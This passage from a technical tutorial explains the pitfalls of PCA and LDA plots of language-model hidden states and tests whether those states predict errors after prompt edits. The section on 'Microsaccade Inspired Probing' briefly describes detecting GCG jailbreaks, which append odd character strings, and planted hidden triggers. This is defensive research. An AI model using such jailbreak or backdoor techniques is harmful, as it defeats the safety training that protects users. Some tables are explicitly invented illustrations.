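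In a plot of an edited prompt's path, the arch would turn at about layer 14 of 28, and a researcher could mistake this for the layer where the edit took effect. But the turning point can also be meaningful. One reader argues in a comment on the post that when a process has real stages, PCA tends to place the turn at the midpoint of its development, even if that isn't halfway through the sequence. A language model's hidden states also don't change by independent random steps from layer to layer, so a random walk is only a baseline for comparison.

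Another commenter suggests a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data to destroy its correlations, reruns the PCA, and compares the variances with the original ones. This guards against components that are pure sampling noise, but a random walk would pass easily because shuffling also destroys the smoothness that produces the arch. A better comparison is with simulated random walks that have the same number of steps and step lengths as the real path. If the real plot looks like the simulated ones, its shape is not evidence of a change at any particular layer.

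Smooth data can cause the same problem even without any randomness. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations". Shinn showed that PCA produces wave-like components when signals vary smoothly in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, even if nothing in them oscillates. Dyer and Kording also point out that very different datasets can share the same principal components, and illustrate this with a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

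Experiments that add typos gradually, from none to 30% of the characters, also produce a smooth series of states. An arch in a PCA plot of these states doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed abruptly at some typo rate.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained a network to predict the properties of atomic nuclei. Its vectors for the number of neutrons formed a helix in the first three principal components, so the researchers had to rule out phantom oscillations. These typically have a different frequency in each component, and the slowest explains the most variance. The network's components had other features that noise would not explain, such as a split between odd and even numbers.

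Kitouni and colleagues also ran the network with only its top components and found that a small number recovered most of its accuracy. Those components therefore contain useful information, but the helix itself may not matter, since another smooth arrangement in the same components might work as well. More convincingly, they fitted a helix equation to the vectors and changed its parameters one at a time. Lengthening the helix shifted the network's predictions by a constant amount, similar to the effect of one term in a standard formula for nuclear binding energy.

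### Rings that vanish and rings that PCA misses

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, August 2026) shows a false ring and a missed one in the same model. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its hidden states along one of eight unrelated directions. About every 20 tokens, the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a small new model on the text alone and averaged its hidden states for each of the eight directions.

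In a PCA plot, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order, but the ring disappeared when Jerpelea recalculated them using only the text before the first switch in each document. The text just after a switch could still carry traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour. Those traces would pull each average towards its neighbours and produce a ring even if the model had not arranged the directions that way.

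It had not disappeared from the hidden states. Jerpelea looked for two vectors, u and v, such that each average μ_i was close to

u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

This pattern explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages at layer 11. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the true order explained the most variance. For two control models, one trained on text with no pushes and the other on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, the true order ranked in the middle.

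The ring is a modest part of the structure. Averaged over all 2,520 orders, the pattern necessarily explains two-sevenths of the variance, or 29%, and the true order explains about nine percentage points more. The rest presumably reflects other relations among the directions. A plot of the first two components mainly shows whichever of these relations has the most variance.

An edit such as a typo can leave the same kind of trace in hidden states several tokens later, so averaging over all the tokens in a prompt mixes the edit's local effect with its effect on the rest of the text. A possible remedy, based on Jerpelea's control, is to recompute the averages using only tokens where the suspected trace can't be present.

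The evidence for another supposed ring is weaker. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) re-examines a textbook PCA plot of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, each described by nine measurements. The first two components explain about 94% of the variance, and the points tend to cluster in the lower half of the plot. Marchetti instead found a ring with no clusters, using t-SNE, which tries to keep each point's neighbours close to it in the plot, and persistent homology, which looks for loops in the data. However, t-SNE produced the ring, and persistent homology found a clear loop, only when Marchetti used cosine distance between specimens.

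Cosine distance may have created the ring. The two PCA components leave out only 6% of the variance, so a ring in the measurements should have been visible in the PCA plot too. Marchetti had rescaled the measurements to put the average specimen at the origin, so cosine distance compared only the specimens' directions from that average and ignored how far away they were. Directions in a plane are points on a circle, so almost any flat cloud that surrounds its average would form a ring under this measure.

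Subtracting the average from a set of hidden states and then dividing each result by its length can produce a false ring in the same way. Lee divides first and then subtracts the average, which avoids the ring when the states point in similar directions, because they then cover only a small patch of the sphere.

### The most prominent difference may be the wrong one

Even without these problems, two clusters that look well separated in a plot and are stable across samples may differ in something other than the answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by adding irrelevant text to prompts, so their experiment is close to an edit experiment.

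In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, about film reviews. For each review, they recorded one hidden state for a prompt ending in "positive" and another for the same prompt ending in "negative". They normalised the "positive" and "negative" states separately, subtracted one from the other for each review, and ran PCA on the differences. They then classified each review by the sign of its score on the first component. On the original prompts, these classifications agreed well with the true sentiment.

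They then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and the first component instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. In a plot of the first three components, the prompts grouped mainly by the added word, and sentiment was less visible. A classifier trained with the correct labels still worked well, so the hidden states still contained information about sentiment.

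The same word appeared in both texts of each pair. If it had only added its own vector to both states, the subtraction would have removed that vector. "Banana" and "Shed" must therefore have changed how the model represented the difference between "positive" and "negative". Subtracting paired states is a common way to remove irrelevant variation, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining variation concerns the answer.

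A more realistic edit had a similar effect. When the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random, the first component tracked Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the component may not represent her opinion itself. It might only reflect whether her word matched the one at the end of the prompt.

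In these plots, changing Alice's opinion would appear to move the hidden state from one class to the other, but the plot alone can't show whether the model's answer would change. A researcher can check by colouring the points by the edit, the correct answer and the model's answer in turn. If the clusters match the edit and not the model's answers, the movement isn't evidence that the answer changed.

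Small changes to a template's wording can also affect whether clusters appear. On the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, true and false answers didn't form clusters in Chinchilla's PCA plot under a standard prompt, but the clusters were somewhat clearer when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally. The effect was less consistent in other models. A plot with no visible clusters may therefore reflect the template more than the model's grasp of the questions.

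Farquhar and colleagues found similar problems with two other methods that don't use labels. One trains a probe to give consistent and confident answers to the two texts in each pair. They proved that this objective can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe can satisfy the objective perfectly by outputting 1 for the first text and 0 for the second when the question has the property, and the reverse otherwise.

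If an edit adds an obvious surface feature, such as a repeated word or a change of style, that feature can easily dominate one of the plot's two axes, given the bias towards simple and common features that Lampinen and colleagues later found in toy networks.

In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) rewrote 653 prompts about mental health in five styles, including that of a clinical note ("Patient reports general emotional uncertainty"). The clinical notes stood apart from most of the other versions in PCA plots for Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5, and they made the models more likely to infer problems the prompt didn't state. These two results don't establish that the edit moved the hidden state into a region for that kind of response.

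But the wording could account for much of the separation. A classifier trained only on word frequencies predicted the response type with 0.89 to 0.94 accuracy. Probes on the hidden states scored 0.73 to 0.83 when Bedoui and colleagues tested them on a style absent from their training data. Bedoui and colleagues also took the hidden state from the last token of the model's reply, so the plots mix differences between prompts with differences between replies. They present the plots as exploratory and warn against treating the clusters as distinct categories.

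### Components that fit only familiar inputs

Principal components may also represent other inputs poorly even when they work well for the inputs used to fit them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by simplifying a network's internal vectors and checking whether it still gave the same outputs. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types, where the task is to choose the closing bracket that matches the most recent unmatched opening one.

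Friedman and colleagues simplified the query and key vectors that determine attention. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between the two tokens. The researchers computed the main directions of these vectors from 1,000 training sequences, using a method closely related to PCA, and kept only the first few.

With only four directions kept, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. The four directions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for unfamiliar sequences.

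They repeated the test with larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java code, using JavaScript, PHP and Go as the new inputs. For most types of character, the simplified networks matched the originals less well on the new languages. The worst case was one attention head when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Keeping 16 of the head's 64 directions left 75% of predictions unchanged on Java and as few as 61% on the other languages. These figures count only the characters that the original network had predicted correctly.

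In one case, the gap between familiar and new inputs did not appear. The simplified networks did about as well on Java code with deeper nesting than in training as on ordinary Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other clues in human-written code may help predict the right bracket. They also think including the new inputs in the fit would reduce some gaps, but not those caused by features that have little variance and matter only in difficult cases.

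A PCA fitted to clean prompts is in a similar position when a researcher uses it to plot edited ones. Typos and rewordings are usually milder changes than a switch of programming language, so the loss may be smaller, but the only way to find out is to measure it. The researcher can replace each hidden state with its reconstruction from the kept components, h̄ + Vz, run the remaining layers, and count how often the model's answer stays the same. The count has to cover clean and edited inputs separately. If the answers agree on 95% of clean prompts and 70% of edited ones, the plot leaves out information that matters more after an edit. (These numbers are invented.)

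## Projections built around the boundary, and how to check them

PCA axes don't depend on any decision boundary, so a PCA plot can hide a crossing. A researcher with a probe, or with labels for the hidden states, can use them to choose axes that show the boundary. But with enough dimensions, such axes can separate classes that don't differ at all.

### Making the boundary a vertical line

The most direct method plots the probe's signed distance as the horizontal coordinate, x, so a state crosses the probe boundary when it crosses the vertical line x = 0. The vertical coordinate is the first principal component of the states after removing the part of each state that lies along w. This component is perpendicular to w and shows the largest variation that the horizontal axis leaves out.

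In the earlier three-coordinate example, the probe had w = (0, 0, 1), and the PCA plot misrepresented both edits. In the new plot, the edit (12, 0, 0) moves the state 12 units vertically and leaves it on the same side of the line. The edit (0, 0, −1.8) moves the state horizontally from 1 to −0.8, across the line. The horizontal axis needs to be stretched relative to the vertical one, because the class averages are only 2 apart while the vertical coordinate has a standard deviation of 10.

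*Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) draws the model's own boundary instead of a probe's, for a network that solves mazes by repeatedly updating its hidden state. It projected 513 successive states onto their first two principal components, which explained 77.0% of the variance. It then converted each point z on a 400 × 260 grid over the plot back into a full state, h̄ + Vz, and ran the network's prediction layer on it. The plotted line between correct and incorrect predictions is only a slice of the output boundary, so a second panel shows the predictions at the states the network actually visited.

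### Axes from class averages

Researchers with labels but no probe can use differences between class averages as axes. Lee and Lee plotted typos and wrong answers this way, using the two differences that three groups give. Their plot shows the distances between the three averages correctly, but individual states may lie far from the plotted plane.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested this kind of axis on correct and hallucinated (plausible but false) answers, using three datasets and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The difference between the class averages accounted for less than 3% of the variance, so a PCA plot could easily have failed to show it. Scoring states along that one direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834.

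The paper's plot for Qwen2.5-7B shows the classes separated on the horizontal axis and overlapping on the vertical one. Across the models and datasets, the class averages were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart. If both classes are normally distributed, a gap of 1.4 still puts about a quarter of the states on the wrong side of a threshold midway between the averages.

The classes overlap on the vertical axis partly by construction, because removing the direction between their averages leaves them with the same average in every remaining direction. This also explains why a linear classifier's AUROC fell to 0.499 when Lee and colleagues removed that direction. Logistic regression gives every dimension a weight of zero when the two training averages are identical, so the same fall would occur in any dataset and isn't evidence about how these models represent false answers.

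### Dividing out the spread within each class

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction that maximizes the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes. For two classes, the earlier formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) gives this direction, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix.

Suppose the negative class has its average at (0, 0) and the positive class at (2, 1). Within each class, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. The difference of means points along (2, 1), while LDA gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), which is almost parallel to the second coordinate. The gap between the averages is 1.24 standard deviations along the difference of means and 2.24 along the LDA direction. If both classes are normally distributed, a threshold midway between the averages would misclassify about 27% of states along the difference of means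 and 13% along the LDA direction.

An edit of (−2, 0) moves a state from (2, 1) to (0, 1). Measured from the midpoint (1, 0.5), the edited state scores 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5 on the difference of means and 0.5 × (−1) + 4 × 0.5 = 1.5 on LDA. The edit therefore crosses the difference-of-means boundary but not the LDA boundary.

LDA plots also change distances. *Leaf Morphology, Taxonomy and Geometric Morphometrics*, a guide for biologists, explains that they rescale the data so that one unit equals one standard deviation within a class. The length of an edit's arrow in such a plot is therefore not proportional to how far the edit moved the hidden state. LDA also gives at most seven axes for eight classes and only one for two classes, so the second axis of a two-class plot has to come from another method, such as PCA on the remaining dimensions.

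The difficult part is estimating Σ. For states of 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and its inverse doesn't exist if there are too few examples. A common remedy, shrinkage, pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix with equal variance in every direction. Lee and colleagues compared several methods on the same hidden states:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
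| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| The same regression after giving every direction equal variance | 0.790 |

Accounting for the spread helped when the spread was estimated cautiously. Equalising the variance completely made the results worse, probably because it amplified directions that contained only noise.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, combined LDA with a boundary-style plot. They had GPT-5 label passages of three open models' written reasoning with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. They reduced the hidden states to 128 dimensions with PCA and then to seven with LDA. For each operation, the horizontal axis was the difference between the average of its passages and the average of all others, and the vertical axis was the first principal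 component of the remaining variation. They fitted every step on training data and plotted only held-out passages.

The vertical axis shows the largest variation left within the seven LDA dimensions, which may be a small part of the variation in the original states. Jeong and colleagues treat the plots as illustrations and base their conclusions on held-out scores. Without LDA, the average AUROC hardly changed for Qwen3-8B (0.938, against 0.937 with LDA) and fell from 0.899 to 0.872 for Gemma 4 31B, so LDA didn't create the separation.

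### The same measurements in two plots

Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu (2025), in *Microsaccade Inspired Probing*, made PCA and LDA plots of the same data. Their edit changes the positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the text, but not the words. They ran each text with and without an extra copy of this encoding, then measured how much each attention head's pattern and the next-token probabilities changed. They aimed to detect false statements, toxic text, attempts to get round a model's safety training (jailbreaks) and hidden triggers planted in a model.

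In the PCA plots, GCG jailbreaks, which append a string of odd characters, separated clearly from normal text. True and false statements separated weakly, and toxic and harmless text barely separated. The LDA plots had much sharper margins. Melo and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same measurements, and the table gives its results on held-out texts for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Separation in PCA plot | Held-out AUROC | Held-out accuracy |
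|---|---|---|---|
| GCG jailbreaks | Clear | 1.000 | 100% |
| WikiData (true or false) | Weak | 0.998 | 96% |
| Questions1000 (true or false) | Weak | 0.920 | 82% |
| Surge AI (toxic or not) | Minimal | 0.910 | 82% |
| Real Toxicity Prompts | Minimal | 0.847 | 80% |

The PCA plots understated the separation, most obviously for WikiData. The LDA plots show that some direction separates the plotted texts, but the paper doesn't state whether those texts were held out from the fit. This matters because Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so each text yields 1,025 measurements, and the Surge AI dataset has only 1,000 texts. With more measurements than texts, a linear projection could separate the texts under any labels. Toxic text still looked harder to separate than the rest in the LDA plots, which suggests the separation wasn't purely due to overfitting.

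The held-out scores are better evidence, though they test the neural network rather than the LDA axis. All but one of the 33 accuracies in the study are multiples of two percentage points, so the test sets probably had about 50 texts each. An accuracy of 82% on 50 texts has a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 90%.

Neither kind of plot shows hidden states crossing a decision boundary. Each measurement records only the size of a change, not its direction, so a cluster contains texts for which the edit causes changes of similar size. The classes are kinds of text, and the plots don't show whether the edit changed any answer.

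### Separating shuffled labels

An axis fitted to labels can separate the labeled classes even if the labels are meaningless. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, studied the extreme case, in which all training points of one class project to a single value and all those of the other class project to a second value. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, call this complete data piling. Like fitting arbitrary labels exactly, it requires that the number of points exceed the number of dimensions by at most one.

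The same three points in two dimensions can be labelled in two ways, with a different direction separating the classes perfectly each time. If (2, 1) and (1, 2) are positive and (0, 0) is negative, the direction (1, 1) gives scores of 3, 3 and 0. If we swap the labels of (1, 2) and (0, 0), the direction (1, −2) gives 0 for both positive points and −3 for the negative one.

Many directions pile the data in this way, and the maximal data piling direction puts the two classes' values furthest apart. Its formula resembles LDA's but uses the covariance of all the data together and a generalised inverse, which always exists. A maximum-margin probe similarly piles part of its training data. The examples on its margin all have scores of exactly +1 or −1, so they form two vertical lines in a boundary-aligned plot.

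Suppose we draw 100 random states of 4,096 independent numbers, each with variance 1, and randomly label 50 positive and 50 negative. Both classes come from the same distribution, but their averages differ by chance. The squared distance between the averages is about 4,096 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 164, so they are about 12.8 apart. The table shows what a plot would contain for the 100 training states and for new states from the same source.

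| Horizontal axis | Training states | New states |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Two clusters 12.8 apart, each with a standard deviation of about 1 | One cluster midway between them, with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Maximal data piling | Two single values 12.6 apart | One cluster midway between them, with a standard deviation of 1 |

The training plot looks like a perfect result on either axis, but in the held-out plot the two labels are mixed in a single cluster and the AUROC is about 0.5. Real hidden states don't have equal variance in every direction, which weakens the effect for the difference of means. If the variation were spread evenly over only 100 directions, the gap would be about 2 standard deviations, though data piling would still be exact.

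The same problem occurs in other fields. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* tested PLS-DA, a relative of LDA, on random points with random labels. The method separated the labels perfectly once there were at least twice as many features as samples. *From Samples to Insights into Metabolism*, a review of methods for measuring small molecules in living things, describes plots with between-group variation on the horizontal axis and within-group variation on the vertical, and warns that they can show separation in random data. It recommends refitting the model many times with permuted labels.

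The same control works on real hidden states. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 states from each of three models that handle images and text. With random labels, held-out accuracy averaged between 47.8% and 48.6%, and no layer of any model exceeded 53%. Probes that distinguished normal inputs from inputs with the image information removed reached at least 99%.

### Checking a plot against the full space

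A researcher can plot a result in two dimensions while using many more to establish it. *From Signals to Trajectories* (Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in a reporting checklist for PCA plots of brain recordings. The checklist also includes the data used to fit PCA, the reconstruction error, the stability of the components, and a comparison with null models or held-out data.

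In one of their examples, which used recordings of people moving or imagining moving a hand, the third component was crucial for telling left from right, so a plot of only the first two would have missed much of the difference. In another example, on seeing faces, Hadid and colleagues plotted three components but kept ten. A classifier using the shared components scored 41.8% on a three-way choice, against 41.7% for one using all 36 sensors, so the reduction did not lower accuracy.

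For edit experiments, the same principle gives a procedure of six steps:

1. **Count crossings in the full space before making any plot.** Use the original probe and the unreduced states h and h′. This prevents the picture from influencing which boundary or threshold the researcher chooses.
2. **Report the retained share of w.** A low value means that the plot can't show the probe boundary properly. A boundary-aligned plot has a share of 1 by construction.
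3. **Count the disagreements between plot and full space.** This catches crossings that appear only in the plot and real ones that the plot hides.
4. **Plot held-out questions only.** Fit the scaling, PCA, LDA and probe on training questions, then apply them unchanged. This exposes data piling and milder overfitting.
5. **Repeat everything with shuffled training labels.** This catches separation that the fitting procedure produces by itself, including through leaks between training and test data.
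6. **Repeat with other random seeds and other samples of questions.** This catches axes and crossings that depend on one split of the data.

The third step needs a line in the plot, either the slice or the refit described earlier. Suppose the plotted part of a clean state contributes 0.5 to its score and the discarded part contributes 2. If an edit changes the plotted part's contribution to −0.5, the slice shows a crossing, but the full score only falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If another state's contributions start at 0.5 and 0 and an edit changes them to 0.4 and −1, the point barely moves in the plot while the full score falls from 0.5 to −0.6.

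Here is an invented result for 500 pairs of clean and edited inputs:

| | Crossing in full space | No crossing in full space |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing in plot | 25 | 35 |
| No crossing in plot | 15 | 425 |

The plot has more errors than its crossing rate suggests (12%, compared with 8% in the full space). Of the 60 crossings in the plot, 35 are false, and the plot misses 15 of the 40 real ones. In a boundary-aligned plot, both error counts should be zero. A nonzero count points to a mistake, such as applying a probe trained on rescaled states to raw ones.

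The shuffled-label control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes only the training labels and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. If several rewrites of a question share a label, they should still share one after the shuffle, or the control will have more independent labels than the real data. Counting crossings of the shuffled boundary is also useful. This boundary tends to run through the middle of the held-out states, so even short displacements will carry some of them across. A high crossing rate is therefore not evidence that a boundary is meaningful.

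Finally, a researcher should report the range of results across seeds, since the clearest plot may be clear by chance. The new samples should also include the kind of text the conclusion will apply to. Lee and colleagues built their axis from prepared pairs of correct and false answers. On those pairs, a full probe had an AUROC of 0.943 for a version of Qwen2.5-7B. The axis had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself. The difference-of-means directions for the two kinds of text were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.095.

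## Whether hidden-state measurements predict output errors

An edit can move a hidden state a long way, or carry it across a probe boundary, without changing the model's answer, so we have to test whether such measurements predict wrong answers. Signs of a likely error can also be found in the output, such as two options with nearly equal logits, and these are much easier to obtain. Measuring hidden states is worth the extra effort only if it predicts errors better than the output does.

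### What counts as a fair comparison

The right baseline depends on which runs of the model the researcher has:

| Available runs | What the output reveals | What the hidden states add |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input only | Clean answer margin, or the entropy of the answer probabilities | Probe score of h |
| Edited input only | The same quantities for the edited input | Probe score of h′ |
| Both | Whether the answer changed | Displacement, gain, crossings |

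When the model has been run on both the clean and the edited question, no hidden-state measurement can detect errors better than comparing the two answers. If the model answered the clean question correctly, a changed answer is an error. Hidden-state measurements from both runs can still show at which layer a failure becomes predictable.

As with any probe, researchers have to test the predictor on new questions and choose the layer using separate data. They also have to test it on new kinds of edit, since a predictor trained only on typos may fail on paraphrases.

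In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) argue that a probe should be compared with the most easily computed signal that could plausibly explain its success. Probing studies often use random directions or word counts instead, which are easy to beat. The paper also recommends scoring the probe and the signal on the same resampled questions, so that the confidence interval applies to the difference between them.

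### Recognising an edit doesn't predict an error

A probe can detect a corrupted input without predicting whether the output will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished corrupted from clean conversations with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong final answer.

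The probe was trained to detect the corruption, so one trained on the final answers might have done better. The result still fits Lee and Lee's finding that Korean typos shifted the hidden states whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. A probe can separate edited from clean inputs almost perfectly and still fail to predict errors.

Displacement has a similar weakness. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) edited images instead of text and measured the last hidden state before the answer in a small Qwen model that takes both images and text. Shifting the image turned the state by about 6° and flipped 6.2% of the answers. Rotating it turned the state by about 13° and flipped 12.2%. Writing a misleading instruction such as "Answer is X" on the image turned the state by about 23° and flipped 19.2%. Edits that moved the state further flipped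 more answers on average, but even the misleading instruction left about four in five answers unchanged.

### How much the clean output reveals

The simplest predictor uses only the model's uncertainty about the original question. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested it on MedGemma-4B, an open Google model for medical images. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a scan shows fluid around the lungs, and reworded each question about five times. They counted a question as flipped if any rewording changed the answer.

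If p is the probability of "Yes" when only "Yes" and "No" are considered, the entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With two possible answers, entropy is highest, at 0.69 nats, when the answers are tied, and it falls as the gap between their logits grows. At a gap of 1.1, the more likely answer has a probability of 0.75 and the entropy is 0.56. At a gap of 3, the probability is 0.95 and the entropy is 0.19. Ranking questions from highest to lowest entropy is therefore the same as ranking them from smallest to largest gap.

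With more than two options, entropy and the gap between the top two answers can rank questions differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give a tie and an entropy of 0.69. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give a higher entropy, 1.33, although the top answer has a clear lead. The gap is the more natural baseline for predicting flips in multiple-choice questions.

On PadChest, a set of X-rays from a different source than the training data, rewording changed the model's answer to 114 of 861 questions (13.2%). The entropy of the original answer predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.823. The AUROC was 0.821 on 196 questions from the same source as the training data, and 0.83 on PadChest with a second model, LLaVA-RAD. Some rewordings changed the meaning, for example from "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?", but the AUROC was still 0.827 without them.

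These numbers came from versions that had received extra training. For MedGemma, the training targeted consistency and cut the share of flipped questions from 74% to 13%. Without the extra training, LLaVA-RAD had an even higher AUROC, 0.95, because it answered "Yes" to 89.6% of the questions whatever the X-ray showed. Its answers therefore rarely flipped, and the few that did were the ones it was least sure of. An AUROC for flips is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy and flip rate.

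Entropy is a property of the original question, so it can't predict which rewording will cause the flip. A measurement of the edited input might predict this.

### Extrapolating from a middle layer

Hu and colleagues first tried to predict failures by using a layer halfway through the network to estimate where the output boundary lies. They used the MMLU questions and six rewrites described earlier, and counted a failure when a rewrite changed the model's answer from correct to wrong.

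The method starts from the clean run. For each wrong option j, let m_j be the logit of the correct option minus the logit of option j. The gradient g_j gives the slope of m_j in every direction around the clean state h. If the layers above were linear and nothing else in the prompt had changed, a displacement δ = h′ − h would change this gap by g_j · δ. The predicted gap is therefore

m_j + g_j · δ

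and the risk score is the predicted loss as a share of the clean gap, taking the worst case over the wrong options:

R = max_j (−g_j · δ / m_j)

The method predicts that the state has crossed the output boundary when R is above 1. Suppose the clean gap is 2, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the edit displaces the state by (−3, 1). The predicted change in the gap is −1.5 − 0.2 = −1.7, so the predicted gap is 0.3 and R is 1.7/2 = 0.85. Since R is below 1, the method predicts that the answer will not change.

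In Qwen3-32B, this prediction almost never changed. R exceeded 1 for one of the 399 it-clefts and for none of the other five types of rewrite, but the model failed on 193 of the 2,394 rewrites.

R also ranked the rewrites poorly by risk. On new questions and new types of rewrite, it had an AUROC of 0.683, while the clean answer margin alone had 0.869. Since R divides by the clean gaps, it contains much of the same information as the margin, and the estimate in its numerator seems to have added more noise than signal. The size of the middle-layer displacement alone scored 0.462, slightly worse than guessing.

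Several of the method's assumptions could have failed. A rewrite may move the hidden state too far for a local slope to be accurate, and it also changes the other tokens' hidden states, which the method ignores. Hu and colleagues conclude only that this approximation, which uses one token at one middle layer, is inadequate. They had to measure how the later layers processed the displacement.

### Adding displacement and gain from late layers

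Their second score combines three numbers: the clean answer margin, the size of the displacement entering a late block of layers, and the gain, which is the size leaving the block divided by the size entering it. A logistic regression turns them into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−Λ)), with Λ = β₀ + β_M z_M + β_D z_D + β_G z_G

The z terms are the three numbers after rescaling with the training data's means and standard deviations. With the fitted weights, predicted risk fell as the margin grew and rose with displacement and gain.

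Hu and colleagues held out one type of rewrite and a fifth of the questions at a time, fitted the score using only the other types and the other questions, and averaged the AUROCs over the six types.

| Model | Clean answer margin alone | With displacement and gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.787 | 0.910 |

The improvement was large and held for every type of rewrite in Qwen, with AUROCs between 0.945 and 0.959. Giving the predictor the type of rewrite didn't improve its predictions for either model. The measurements appear to relate to the risk of failure in the same way for rewrites as different as a checklist that adds a web address and a cleft that rearranges the sentence.

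The AUROC varied a lot with depth. The next table gives it at each measured layer of Qwen, which has 64 layers. The middle column uses the margin and the displacement at that layer. The last column uses the margin, the displacement at the previous measured layer, and the gain between the two layers.

| Layer | Margin and displacement | Margin, displacement and gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
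| 48 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| 50 | 0.885 | 0.906 |
| 52 | 0.895 | 0.923 |
| 54 | 0.918 | 0.953 |
| 56 | 0.918 | 0.916 |

Until about layer 48, adding hidden-state measurements to the clean margin barely improved the prediction of output errors. Part of the later improvement may occur because the model has nearly finished computing the answer. But the score that used the gain fell back at layer 56, so closeness to the output can't be the whole explanation. In Gemma, the useful layers were 38 to 45 of 60, which is earlier relative to the model's depth.

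Hu and colleagues picked layers 52 to 54 for Qwen and 38 to 45 for Gemma by looking at the same MMLU results, and did not repeat the choice inside each training split. The test questions therefore influenced the choice of layers, though not the weights, so 0.953 and 0.910 are probably somewhat too high.

### Comparing rewrites of the same question

A predictor can do well just by recognising hard questions. To remove that advantage, Hu and colleagues compared rewrites of the same question. For Qwen, 92 questions had at least one rewrite that failed and one that didn't, which gave 625 pairs. The clean answer margin is the same for both rewrites in a pair, so it can't predict which one fails.

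The failed rewrite had the larger incoming displacement in 68.0% of the pairs and the larger gain in 77.8%. The sum of the two, after rescaling, identified the failed rewrite 81.4% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a predictor that used only the type of rewrite. This is the clearest evidence that the late-layer measurements contain information about the edit itself, not just about how hard the question was.

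*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows why the within-question test is needed. Kirin studied a small model that runs its 48 layers four times per token, and trained a probe on its hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. But on 1,164 further questions, those probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, predicted about as well as the hidden states.

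The probe scored a right answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time, though the first test had only 73 pairs. On the second set, another language model, trained to read the same 48 tokens as text, did about as well as the probe at comparing answers to the same question. Much of the signal was therefore in the visible reasoning. These answers differed because the model sampled its words at random, not because anyone edited the prompt, but an edit experiment faces the same problem with difficult questions.

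### New questions and a new dataset

Hu and colleagues tested the Qwen score on 241 new MMLU questions, with the layers and weights fixed in advance. A language model wrote natural rewrites, and an automatic filter removed those that seemed to change the task. In each of three rounds, the search kept the four rewrites of each question with the riskiest scores and generated variations of them. Nobody looked at the model's answers to the rewrites until the search had ended.

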